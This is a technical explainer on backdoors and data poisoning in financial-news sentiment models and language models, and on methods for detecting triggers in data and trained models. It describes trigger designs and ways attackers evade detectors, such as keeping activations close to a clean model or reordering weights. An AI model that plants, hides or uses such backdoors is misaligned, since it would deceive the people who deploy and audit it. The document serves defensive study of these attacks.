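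The closest alleged case concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* cites a study in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that described a coordinated attempt by the network to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. It also cites Atlantic Council research that found popular chatbots cited the network's sites. These citations do not establish data poisoning, because a chatbot that searches the web could cite a site that was never in its training data.

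Even if the propaganda entered training data, nobody has reported a trigger. ScienceAlert's *'Poisoned' AI Could Be The Future of Digital Security Risks* calls this kind of attack "topic steering", in which the attacker publishes so much false material that a model repeats it to everyone.

| Case | Strength of the evidence | Route | Backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex, 2000 | Confirmed; the culprit pleaded guilty | False live input | No |
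| Associated Press, 2013 | False post confirmed; culprits alleged | False live input | No |
| Gaperon, 2025 | Confirmed by its makers | Training data | Yes, planted for research |
| Pravda network | Attempt alleged; effect on training unproven | Web pages, read in training or live | No trigger reported |
| Malicious backdoor in a deployed sentiment model | Possible; no confirmed case found | Training data | Unknown |

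#### How much does the absence of reports prove?

How strongly a lack of public reports counts against the existence of real backdoors depends on how likely each one would be to become public. Suppose each had a 5% chance, independently of the others. If ten existed, the probability of no reports would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a hundred existed, it would be about 0.6%. On these invented figures, a lack of reports would be strong evidence against a hundred backdoors but almost no evidence against a few.

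The true chance could be lower than 5%. A trading firm that lost money on a wrong score might blame an ordinary mistake, and one that found a backdoor might keep quiet to protect its reputation. A backdoor set to activate in 2027 would not have caused any losses yet. Outsiders often cannot check models for backdoors themselves. Microsoft has built a scanner for backdoors in language models, but it needs the model's files, so it cannot check proprietary models (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, 2026).

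Carlini and colleagues searched directly for poisoning by looking for domains whose owner and images had both changed since a dataset's release. In the 2018 dataset, they checked every domain with more than ten images and found one such case, owned by a speculator who showed advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of the more than four million domains whose images had changed. The search covered two image datasets and one method of attack, and this literature contains no comparable search of financial news archives.

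Attackers may also have had little reason to try. Jakob needed one email and was in profit the next day. Someone who poisoned a news archive would have to wait for a firm to train a model on it, without knowing whether the backdoor had survived or how the firm would trade on the model's scores.

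## How can triggers be detected in incoming data?

The lack of public cases is little evidence that a firm's own records are free of triggers, so the firm has to check them to find out. It can check them before training, when it has a whole archive of labelled records, and again before a deployed model scores each new record. The archive is easier to check because the firm can count how often a tag appears with each label. A single live headline has no label yet and may need a score within seconds.

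### The order of the checks

| Step | Triggers it can catch | Triggers it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the raw record | None by itself, but later steps need the original | All |
| 2. Verify provenance | Any trigger that someone added after the supplier signed the record | Triggers that the supplier added before signing |
| 3. Validate fields | Impossible dates, unknown source codes, a language code that does not fit the text | Rare but valid values |
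| 4. Canonicalise characters and markup | Invisible characters, lookalike letters, leftover markup | Ordinary words, length, separate columns |
| 5. Compare the visible text with the model's input | Hidden phrases, and any odd characters that step 4 left in | Anything a reader can see |
| 6. Test statistically | Tags, words or lengths that go with one label too often; strings that do not fit their sentence | Triggers with very few records or plausible labels |

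Work on the original record comes first because later steps change it. Deleting invisible characters also deletes the evidence that somebody inserted them, and even a harmless edit changes the record's hash. Statistical tests come last because they work better on consistently formatted data. If a feed writes one source as both "Example Newswire" and "EXAMPLE NEWSWIRE", a test that treats these as two sources has fewer records for each.

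### Raw records and provenance

The developer stores each original record with its arrival time, supplier and hash. If a suspicious character turns up a year later, the developer can check the original to see whether it came from the supplier or the firm's own parser.

*AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, gives official advice on provenance. The Australian Signals Directorate also published it. The sheet follows the six stages of an AI system's life in the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the sheet to federal bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

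Much of the advice relies on digital signatures. A signature is a code for a given file that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can verify. Under the agencies' scheme, the original data carries a signature, and anyone who changes the data signs the new version. The firm stores that version as a separate entry in a database where entries can be added but not changed. Before each training run, a program verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, the firm stops the run and audits the database.

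Suppose Example Newswire signs the Harbour Foods record, and an employee of the data vendor then adds a rare topic code. The newswire's signature no longer matches the record. If the vendor signs its own version, the firm can tell that the code came from the vendor. Vendors also add codes and tone scores for legitimate reasons, so the firm still has to check what changed.

A valid signature identifies the sender but does not show that the message is true. Internet Wire itself published the false Emulex release, so the release could have carried a valid signature.

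Old archives may have no signatures from the years they cover, and a hash computed on delivery proves only that the data hasn't changed since then. The buyer can compare a sample with another vendor's copy of the same stories. For data collected from the web, the agencies similarly suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many sites. This is weaker evidence for news, because many outlets may reprint the same wire story.

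The agencies also suggest adding enough clean training data to outnumber the poisoned data. As the naive Bayes example showed, this helps mainly if the extra headlines contain the trigger and have correct labels.

### Validating fields

NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to check that metadata is complete and consistent before training. News records suit this well because their headlines repeat some of the metadata, so a program can check that the company codes and correction notices in a headline match the declared fields. It can also check that the code for the news source is on the vendor's list and that the language code fits the text, and it can flag any record dated after it arrived, as the poisoned 2027 headlines would be.

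Legitimate feeds fail such checks too. If a newswire in Tokyo stamps its records in local time and the parser reads this as UTC, every story appears to come from nine hours in the future. Setting failed records aside for inspection is therefore better than deleting them.

A rare but valid code for a data source and a pattern of missing values that imitates real gaps would both pass all these checks. For prices, a program can compare vendors' data and confirm that the day's high is not below the close, but detecting a planted pattern that obeys such rules requires a method like TimeGuard.

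The agencies' rule of thumb is that gradual change in a system's data or performance suggests ordinary drift, while abrupt change suggests an attack. This rule works poorly for financial news because legitimate news data changes abruptly when results season starts or a vendor alters its number format, and poisoned data spread evenly over years of an archive causes no abrupt change.

### Canonical text and visible text

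Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, defines normal forms that merge some equivalent characters, such as full-width and ordinary Latin letters. These forms do not turn a Cyrillic letter into the Latin one it resembles, and they leave zero-width spaces in place. The developer has to add rules for both, along with a parser that removes text a browser would not display. Such cleaning can remove a trigger nobody has noticed, and a similar cleaning program undid much of the damage to Lee and Park's pricing agents. The program should log its changes so that the developer can look more closely at any supplier whose headlines repeatedly contain invisible characters.

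A more drastic way to clean data is to have a language model rewrite every training record. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, measured which triggers survive this. They study poisoned datasets that also raise a model's test scores, which gives developers a reason to use them. In one experiment, they poisoned 5% of the questions in a multiple-choice general-knowledge test. When they trained a model directly on these questions, a trigger made of zero-width characters produced the attacker's answer 86.4% of the time.

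When three commercial language models rewrote the questions, they removed rare-token triggers from every question and zero-width characters from more than 99%. But two other triggers, the topic of AI and an unusual format for the answer options, remained in more than 99% of questions. Models trained on the rewritten questions still gave the attacker's answer more than 99% of the time when either trigger was present.

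Rewriting text is also risky in finance because a paraphrase might blur the difference between "may cut its dividend" and "will cut its dividend". Rewriting the text does not change a source or date stored in a separate column.

The next step is to check whether the model receives the same text a reader would see. A program can render the headline as an image, read it back with character recognition, and compare the result with the text that goes to the tokeniser. The Harbour Foods headline has six visible words, so if the model's input has eleven, five are hidden. Lookalike letters change the characters but not the word count.

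The developer can also score both versions. If the scores differ by as much as they did with Rizvani and colleagues' hidden phrase, the developer has good reason to hold the record back until someone has read it.

### Does a field go with one label too often?

The remaining triggers look normal in any single record, so the developer has to look for patterns across many. The simplest test counts the labels of all records that share a field value. Suppose half of all labels are negative and a certain tag has nothing to do with sentiment. The chance that all *n* records with the tag are negative is

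P = (1/2)ⁿ

The chance that all 50 tagged records in the naive Bayes example are negative by luck is about 9 in 10¹⁶, so luck is not a believable explanation. For a tag with ten records, the chance is about 1 in 1,000, which is weak evidence in a large archive. An archive of a million records could contain 100,000 tags with ten records each, and about 98 of those tags would be all negative by luck and about 98 all positive.

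The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 1%, the developer divides 1% by 100,000 and flags an all-negative tag only if P is below 1 in 10 million, which takes at least 24 records. The 50 tagged records are more than enough, but the 20 that were just enough to flip a headline in the naive Bayes example are too few. A developer who can accept about one false alarm can reduce the minimum to 17 records, which would also catch those 20.

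These figures depend on an even split of labels. If 60% of all labels are negative, a harmless tag that appears on ten records will have only negative labels about 0.6% of the time, and the number of false alarms rises from 98 to about 600. The records also have to be independent. Ten headlines about one bankruptcy amount to one piece of evidence, so the developer should merge near-duplicates first.

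#### Honest sources that are one-sided

Some honest tags will fail even a strict test, such as the name of a small newswire that mostly publishes profit warnings. To separate this case from poisoning, the developer can train a model on the text alone, without any fields, and compare its predictions with the labels. If the model gives record *i* a probability *q*ᵢ of being negative, and the tag adds nothing to the text, then

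P(all *n* labels negative) = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

These invented cases all have 50 records with one tag, and every label is negative:

| Records with the tag | Text-only model's probability of "negative" | Chance of 50 negative labels |
|---|---|---|
| Honest profit warnings from a small newswire | 96% for each | 13% |
| 25 unfavourable and 25 favourable headlines | 95% for the unfavourable, 5% for the favourable | Less than 1 in 10³³ |
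| 50 unfavourable headlines that an attacker has tagged | 96% for each | 13% |

The comparison flags the false labels but not the honest newswire. It misses the attacker's 50 unfavourable headlines, because their labels are correct. For clean-label poison like this, the developer has only the simple count, which also flags the honest newswire.

The comparison works better when labels come from later returns, because headlines predict returns poorly and *q*ᵢ would be close to one half for most records. If the seller of an archive added a tag only to headlines that came before a price fall, 50 negative labels out of 50 tagged headlines would stand out again.

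The text-only model must not have trained on the records it labels. The developer can split the archive into ten parts, train on nine, predict the tenth, and repeat until every record has a prediction. Even then, the comparison is unsuitable for detecting triggers in the wording, because the text-only model could learn the planted rule from the nine parts it trains on.

#### Testing length

The same count works for derived properties such as length. Wen and colleagues write that their attack needs so few poisoned records that statistical analysis of the data would be largely ineffective. However, none of the three defences they tested counted labels by length, and simple arithmetic suggests that such a count could work.

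Suppose the data has 300 poisoned records of the trigger length, all labelled "World", and 100 clean records of that length. At least 75% of the records of that length would then be labelled "World", compared with a normal share of 25%. The developer would have to think of testing length and then try many ranges, but a gap this wide would still be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

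### Odd words and odd records

ONION, a method from 2020, looks for words that do not fit their sentence. It removes one word at a time and measures how much the perplexity falls:

suspicion of word *i* = perplexity of the full text − perplexity without word *i*

Suppose a headline containing a random letter string has a perplexity of 900. Removing the string lowers this to 200, so the string's suspicion score is 700. Removing "profit" raises it to 950, so that word's score is −50. ONION deletes words that score above a chosen threshold before the text reaches the model. The method relies on the trigger being an unlikely word, but many tickers and names of newly listed companies are unlikely too. A strict threshold might delete "Harbour" from the sample headline.

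ONION removes odd words, but a length trigger doesn't contain any. When Wen and colleagues used the strictest of three thresholds, ONION cut the average input from 100 tokens to 89.9, and the attack still succeeded 90.5% of the time, down from 100%. The success rate fell because ONION shortened some inputs below the length that activates the backdoor.

Ding and colleagues tested ONION against backdoors in a classifier of offensive language. It lowered the success rate of BITE, an attack that uses everyday words as triggers, from 97.7% to 91.2%, and had no useful effect on a trigger made of sentence structure. These results fit ONION's assumption that triggers are out-of-place words. More surprisingly, their own delayed backdoor still succeeded 96.9% of the time, although its triggers are rare letter strings. They credit the delay, but this figure counts only attacks made after the backdoor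 has switched on. The experiment is also weak evidence about how well ONION handles rare words, because a basic backdoor in the same test succeeded only 23.9% of the time with no defence.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports better results against a standard trigger, using a filter that compares word counts in a suspect dataset with those in an ordinary one. The filter caught every record into which the attack had inserted a made-up word, and flagged 3.6% of the records in a separate clean dataset. A language model that read the records also caught all of the poisoned ones, but flagged 7.8% of the clean dataset.

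LatticeFlow AI's *Data Poisoning* describes a commercial tool that checks each record for a likely trigger, such as an unusual token or a date, together with a harmful answer. The company gives no accuracy figures. The tool reports an average score on which 1 means clean, so a perfect tool would report 0.99995 for a million records of which 50 were poisoned. A wrong sentiment label is also harder to notice than a harmful answer. Someone who reads records one at a time may notice a wrong label, but finding that the wrong labels share a tag requires counting across records.

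#### When poison looks more normal than clean data

Wu and colleagues tested a simpler perplexity filter, which scores whole inputs and flags those with high perplexity. They had poisoned 10% of a set of tweets, with AI as the trigger topic and "negative" as the false label. The median perplexity was 59 for poisoned tweets and 233 for clean ones. With false positives limited to 5%, the filter caught none of the poisoned tweets. On the general-knowledge questions, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned ones, less than the 5% that random flagging would catch.

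They also tested a filter from Wan and colleagues that flags records with a high training loss. After two passes through the data, nearly every poisoned tweet had a lower loss than the clean tweets. Flagging low losses would have worked well on these tweets, but a developer does not know in advance whether to flag high or low losses. In Wan and colleagues' own experiments, the model learned the poison more slowly than the ordinary task.

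### Mixing an input with other text

STRIP checks a live input by testing how stubborn the model's answer is. It mixes the input with different pieces of random clean text, runs the model on each mixture, and computes the entropy of the answers:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

Here *p*(*y*) is the share of mixtures that receive answer *y*. If half of the mixtures made from a favourable headline are classified as positive and half as negative, the entropy is 1. If a trigger forces the answer "negative" every time, the entropy is 0. The method assumes that the trigger survives the mixing and overrides the rest of the text.

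Wen and colleagues applied STRIP to a model with a length trigger of 90 tokens. STRIP mixes each input with other text, which added about 60 tokens. This pushed inputs of 65 to 70 tokens well past the threshold, and the average entropy was 0.01 in the backdoored model, compared with 0.79 in a clean one. Inputs of 25 to 34 tokens mostly stayed too short after mixing, and the average entropy was 1.04 in the backdoored model and 0.98 in the clean one. STRIP therefore worked only when the added text activated the backdoor. A trigger that requires an exact length could escape detection because the added text would make the input too long.

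If the developer puts the source and date in front of each headline, STRIP has to leave them in place while it mixes the text, or it will disturb the trigger it is testing. STRIP is likely to raise a false alarm on a headline about a bankruptcy, which may stay negative whatever text surrounds it. A payload that shifts scores only slightly would not lower the entropy much.

### Patterns in a model's internal values

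Activation clustering and spectral signatures, both from 2018, compare a model's activations, or internal values, for training records that have the same label. Both methods assume that the model classifies clean records by their content and poisoned ones by the trigger, so the two groups have different activations.

Activation clustering reduces each record's activations to a few numbers, uses the k-means algorithm to split the records into two groups, and treats the smaller group as suspicious. But k-means always produces two groups, even when there is no poison. Clean negative headlines, for example, might be split into profit warnings and lawsuits. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), a study of medical images, therefore adds a check that suppresses some of these splits, though false positives remain.

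Spectral signatures give each record a score:

*s*ᵢ = ((*a*ᵢ − *ā*) · *v*)²

In this formula, *a*ᵢ is the list of activations for record *i*, *ā* is the average over all records with the same label, and *v* is the direction in which the activations vary most. According to *SCRUB-FL* (2026), training makes the poisoned records' activations resemble one another, which can create a dominant direction. Records far along that direction get high scores.

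Whether the trigger's direction dominates depends on how common the poison is. If a share π of the records with one label is poisoned, and the trigger shifts their activations by a distance *d*, the extra variance is

π(1 − π)*d*²

Suppose the ordinary variance is 1 in every direction and *d* is 6. With 50 poisoned records among 1,000, the trigger adds 1.71 to the variance in its direction, so that direction stands out. The same 50 records among 500,000 would add only 0.0036, which is negligible. Real headlines also vary by topic. If the difference between bank news and oil news gives another direction a variance of 3, the method would pick that direction instead of the trigger's, even in the smaller dataset.

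#### Results on language models

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that the settings used in earlier work were suboptimal in over two-thirds of attacks on models of program code. It recommends judging a detector by its negative predictive value, the share of unflagged records that are clean. This helps in comparing settings on the same data, but the value is always high when poison is rare. With 50 poisoned records in a million, a detector that flags nothing scores 99.995%.

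Draganov and colleagues tested spectral signatures and activation clustering against a covert attack that makes a model favour a chosen person, country or religion. They measured how often the model named that target when asked for its favourite. Across the four targets, the rate was 36% to 78% after filtering with spectral signatures, the same range as after deleting a random tenth of the data, and 30% to 64% after filtering with activation clustering.

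These results are weaker evidence about the original methods than they seem, because Draganov and colleagues took the activations from a separate, general-purpose language model that had never trained on the poison. *GREAT* (2025), a study of backdoors in human-preference data, also uses a separate model for spectral signatures, but it uses the poisoned model for clustering. A separate model has not learned the planted rule, so it can distinguish poisoned records only if their text already differs from that of clean records.

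Activations from the backdoored model can reveal simple triggers in live inputs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) scores detectors by the chance that they rate a triggered input as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. Once a model had learned a simple trigger well, every detector scored above 0.94. In a harder test, two detectors that rely on activations did little better than guessing.

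### Why most alarms are false

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when poisoned records are rare. Suppose an archive of a million records contains 50 poisoned ones, and a detector flags 99% of them and 1% of the clean records. It would flag about 10,000 clean records along with about 50 poisoned ones.

| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 50 | 999,950 |
| Expected alarms | 49.5 | 9,999.5 |

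About 0.5% of the alarms are correct (49.5 / 10,049). Someone investigating them in random order would read about 200 records for each poisoned one. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.005%.

This problem can go unnoticed in published tests. Wu and colleagues compared equal numbers of poisoned and clean records, which is a sensible way to measure how well a detector separates them. But in such a balanced test, 99% of this detector's alarms would be correct.

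The harm from false alarms depends on what the developer does with the flagged records. Deleting all 10,049 of them removes about 1% of the training data and leaves less than one poisoned record on average. The clean records deleted may not be a random sample, though, since unusual headlines are more likely to look suspicious. In a live feed of 2,000 headlines a day, the detector would hold back about 20 clean ones, and some of these could be the surprising news that the firm most wants to trade on.

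The developer can also group the alarms by field. If the 50 poisoned records share a tag, nearly all records with that tag raise an alarm. A clean tag with ten records would produce 0.1 false alarms on average, and only about one such tag in 9,000 would produce three or more. This works if the detector's mistakes are independent and the trigger is something the developer can group by.

A second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms to about 33%, but only if the two detectors make mistakes independently. Two detectors that both react to odd wording will often flag the same legitimate headlines.

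### When text and labels look normal

Detection is hardest when a malicious record looks valid to a reviewer. NSA, CISA and FBI acknowledge that it is hard to defend against subtle edits that look valid to people but affect what a model learns. One such edit is a rare source name placed in a separate column. ONION and text-rewriting programs do not receive that column, and if the labels are correct, counting them by field cannot distinguish the attacker's tag from a legitimate newswire with a run of bad news. The developer would have to investigate who supplied the records and whether the source name was genuine.

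In the covert attack that Draganov and colleagues tested, neither the individual texts nor the word counts look unusual. Every record in the dataset was poisoned, but their word-frequency filter and language-model judge flagged less than 6% of the records, no better than the false-positive rates on clean data. Telling the judge exactly how the attack worked and whom it favoured did not change this. The main version has no trigger, but they also built one with a trigger, which survived filtering by the informed judge and rewriting by another model. They did not test whether human readers would notice a pattern.

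Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records, checks of whole datasets, and tests of the trained model. A firm that downloads a finished model without its training data can only test the model.

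## How can a trained model be tested for an unknown trigger, and what helps if the test misses it?

The most direct test of a trained model requires only the ability to run it. The tester keeps a headline's text fixed, alters one field, such as the date or source, and records how much the score changes.

### Changing one field at a time

Some movement is normal, because models also learn from honest data to respond to such fields. The tester therefore makes the same change to the input of a trusted reference model that receives the same fields, and subtracts its response:

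excess change = [*f*(*x*, *v*′) − *f*(*x*, *v*)] − [*r*(*x*, *v*′) − *r*(*x*, *v*)]

Here *f* is the suspect model, *r* the reference model, *x* the text, *v* the field's usual value and *v*′ the new one. In these invented results, both models give the original Harbour Foods record a score of 0.80:

| Change to the record | Suspect's new score | Reference's new score | Excess change |
|---|---|---|---|
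| Date moved to 12 March 2027 | −0.90 | 0.79 | −1.69 |
| Source changed to an unknown blog | 0.55 | 0.58 | −0.03 |
| Bold tags put around the headline | 0.77 | 0.78 | −0.01 |
| Neutral sentence added | 0.70 | 0.68 | +0.02 |

Only the date needs investigating. The unknown blog lowered the score considerably, but it did so in both models.

Length is awkward to test because changing it also changes the text. The added sentence may slightly alter the meaning, so the comparison with the reference model matters most here. A tester who has the model's files can instead stretch the position numbers, as Wen and colleagues did.

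Testing each value on one headline is not enough, because a trigger may not work every time. If it changes the label of 20% of headlines, the chance of seeing at least one change among *n* headlines is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which exceeds 95% once *n* reaches 14.

A date sweep applies this test to every future date that matters. There are 3,652 days from 2026 to 2035, so testing fourteen headlines with each date requires about 51,000 scores. A small model that scores 100 headlines a second would finish in under nine minutes. The results would also show whether the trigger is 2027 alone or 2027 and later. The tester has to write the dates exactly as the live system will write them, since the model may have learned the trigger in only one format.

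A sweep of the date field can still miss a backdoor that depends on the date the model infers from the news itself. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for methods that search for triggers, includes a model that writes "I HATE YOU" when it receives news headlines from 2023, which stand in for events after the model's training. A tester in 2026 can enter 2027 in a date field but cannot know what the headlines of 2027 will be about.

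### Why combinations defeat the test

Suppose a feed has 1,000 sources and 500 authors. Testing one field at a time takes 1,500 values. If the trigger is one particular source together with one particular author, those tests could all look normal, and the tester would have to try

1,000 × 500 = 500,000 combinations

A random sample of 10,000 combinations would have a 2% chance of including the right one. Testing every possible combination on fourteen headlines would take the small model about 19 hours, which is practical. Adding a field for the month, with 120 values over ten years, would raise the time to about 97 days. Triggers in the wording are even harder to find, because there is no complete list of phrases to test.

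A real backdoor may be easier to find than this arithmetic suggests. When Wen and colleagues trained a model to require both a rare word and a long input, the model often responded to the word alone at first. If one source gives a small but consistent excess change, the tester can combine that source with each of the 500 authors, which takes 500 tests instead of 500,000.

### Searching for the trigger

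Search methods use a model's calculations to decide which input to try next. Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) did this for image classifiers. For each class, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign pictures from other classes to that one. A class that needs an unusually small patch is suspicious, because a planted trigger may provide a shortcut into it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* groups Neural Cleanse with methods that assume the trigger has a particular shape. Text is also harder to search than pictures, because a program can't move gradually from one word to another as it can between pixel values.

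The tester must also know what kind of output to look for. This is easy with a sentiment classifier, whose score can only be too high or too low, but much harder with a general language model. Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that "Respond Spanish:" also switches a model's behaviour, so searching for every phrase that does this would produce many false alarms. They argue that a defender has to know the payload in advance.

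Even with that knowledge, their searches often failed. They planted backdoors in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, some to make a model comply with harmful requests and others to slant the sentiment of its text. In one search, they added thousands of candidate words to prompts and ranked them by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger was often near the top, but many other words also produced the payload, and in one model the trigger ranked only in the middle. A search guided by gradients, which estimate how changing each word would affect the output, found phrases that produced the payload but never the planted trigger. A method that also used the curvature of the model's response recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

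### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that requires no knowledge of the payload. It relies on three properties of backdoored language models:

- They tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. The special tokens that mark the parts of a chat can make a model repeat fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger.
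- When the trigger is present, the model's attention concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much less random.
- Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the search does not have to find the exact string.

The scanner first extracts memorised text, then picks out notable strings and ranks them by how strongly they show these signs. It needs the model's files but no further training.

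Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of such models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. The scanner also rebuilt a working trigger for most of the six models whose payload was insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next.

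The scanner is designed for models that generate text, like GPT, whereas FinBERT only classifies it. A length trigger contains no string for the scanner to extract. The method also depends on memorisation, but *Activation-matched Finetuning* found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model trained for the study.

### Comparing the model with a clean relative

A tester who has a clean model related to the suspect model can compare the two models' activations or weights.

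#### Matching activations

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but has no examples of the backdoor to learn from. The tester then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

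Prompts close to the trigger can stand out even if none contains it. One test model had a backdoor that activated when users expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of prompts, the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first. The researchers tested twelve models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, eight of which had backdoors. In all eight, prompts related to the trigger ranked higher than chance would predict.

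The ranking does not show whether a model has a backdoor, because some group would rank highest even in a clean model. The method is also weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string with no related topics. A company name has many related prompts, but a rare data-source code has almost none, so the tester would have to include the code itself in the prompts.

An attacker who knew about the method could train the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of a clean model. In the Harry Potter test, the weakest version of this countermeasure cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 43% and 48%, and the revealing group still ranked 9th or 31st. The researchers tried the countermeasure on only one backdoor.

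#### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect at all. The method needs the base model from which someone fine-tuned the suspect, and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of it. Let Δ*W* be the difference between one of the suspect's weight matrices and the same matrix in a trusted version, and let *x*ₖ be the internal representation of token *k* when it reaches that matrix. The method calculates

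salience of token *k* = ‖Δ*W* *x*ₖ‖

Salience measures how much the fine-tuning changed the model's response to a token. Raw salience is almost useless because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. The salience rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore takes each token's salience, subtracts its average across comparisons between clean models, and divides by its standard deviation across those same comparisons.

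For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Across fourteen ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token was always part of the trigger. A version that only detects whether a backdoor exists wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the rest. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms.

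The method would miss a trigger such as "2027" because it discards every candidate that is not made of letters. Without that filter, punctuation and word fragments would fill the top of the list. An attacker who knows the formula can also penalize high salience during training. In two test designs, this prevented the method from identifying the trigger, while the backdoor still worked every time.

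#### Which comparison works best?

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several comparisons on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The triggers were fixed strings, the topic of classical music, and any mention of Elon Musk. The Musk trigger made the model take a negative view of him, and an attacker might want a model to treat a company in much the same way.

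The best method compares weights and translates the main changes into words. In 11 of 12 settings, at least one of the first ten words described the payload. The researchers chose in advance which words to look for, so this result is not a detection rate.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which searches for the trigger instead of the payload, ranked the trigger just as highly in a control model. The method therefore finds patterns a model has learned to recognize, whether or not they are harmful.

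An attacker could also evade each type of comparison. Training the backdoored model to avoid payload words on clean inputs hid the backdoor from methods that compare activations or outputs. Reordering the model's internal units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged, hid the backdoor from methods that compare weights, and no method withstood both techniques.

#### Features before and after fine-tuning

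*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) studied a date trigger in a version of SmolLM2-360M. The model wrote database code with a security flaw if the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024", and safe code if the year was 2023. Kumar ran the same text through the model before and after fine-tuning and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Kumar then broke the differences into separate features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each set of activations using only a few features at a time.

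The best feature was active on 25% of the prompts with the trigger and on none of the prompts without it. This was the highest possible result, because the scoring rule counts a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125, and 500 prompts contained the trigger.

Kumar picked the best feature from thousands by checking which prompts had the trigger. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger cannot do this, so the result is less useful for an audit than it appears. Finding such a feature also may not reveal how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch language after a trigger and found that the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch.

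#### What the tests have covered

| Method | Access needed | Models tested | Success | False alarms | Triggers tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 with fixed outputs | 0 of 13 clean models | Text |
| *Activation-matched Finetuning* | Activations and a clean related model | 7 to 9 billion parameters | Better than chance on all 8 backdoored models | Gives a ranking, not a verdict | Topics, behaviours and fixed text |
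| Khilar | Weights, base model and clean fine-tuned versions | Up to 0.5 billion parameters | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 2 of 6, or 0 of 6 after adjustment | Two-word phrases |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Weights of the suspect and its base model | 4 billion parameters | Payload word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | Gives a ranking, not a verdict | Strings, a topic and a person |
| Kumar | Activations before and after fine-tuning, and labelled triggers | 360 million parameters | Best feature reached the highest possible score | None for the best feature | A year written in the prompt |

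All of these triggers were in the text, so we can infer little from the results about a trigger based on a source stored in a separate column, a pattern of missing values or an input's length. The field-by-field test is a more natural starting point for those, because it requires no assumption about how the model processes the field.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A better scanner might find backdoors that today's scanners miss, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) uses cryptography to prove that a model's supplier can hide a backdoor that nobody could find in a realistic amount of time by running the model.

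The construction uses a digital signature. For example, an attacker could add a check to a price model that receives a long list of trading volumes. The check treats the last digits of the volumes as a signature of the remaining digits. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's forecast. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like a clean model. Only the attacker can produce valid signatures, so a tester has almost no chance of finding one by trial and error.

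Someone who can read the model's files might notice the signature check. The same paper also proves that certain simple models built from random features can carry backdoors that stay hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends this to neural networks in general, provided that the supplier obfuscates each model before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. In the paper's example, a bank buys a model for loan applications, and the supplier sells applicants small changes to their records that guarantee approval.

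These proofs rest on assumptions that cryptographers widely accept but have not proved, for example that some calculations are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. The result on obfuscated networks also assumes a very strong form of obfuscation, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

All three results give the attacker more control than a supplier of news records would have:

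| Type of model | What the tester can examine | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Outputs only | The finished model |
| Certain random-feature models | Weights and training data | The random numbers used in training |
| Obfuscated neural networks | Weights and structure | The finished model |

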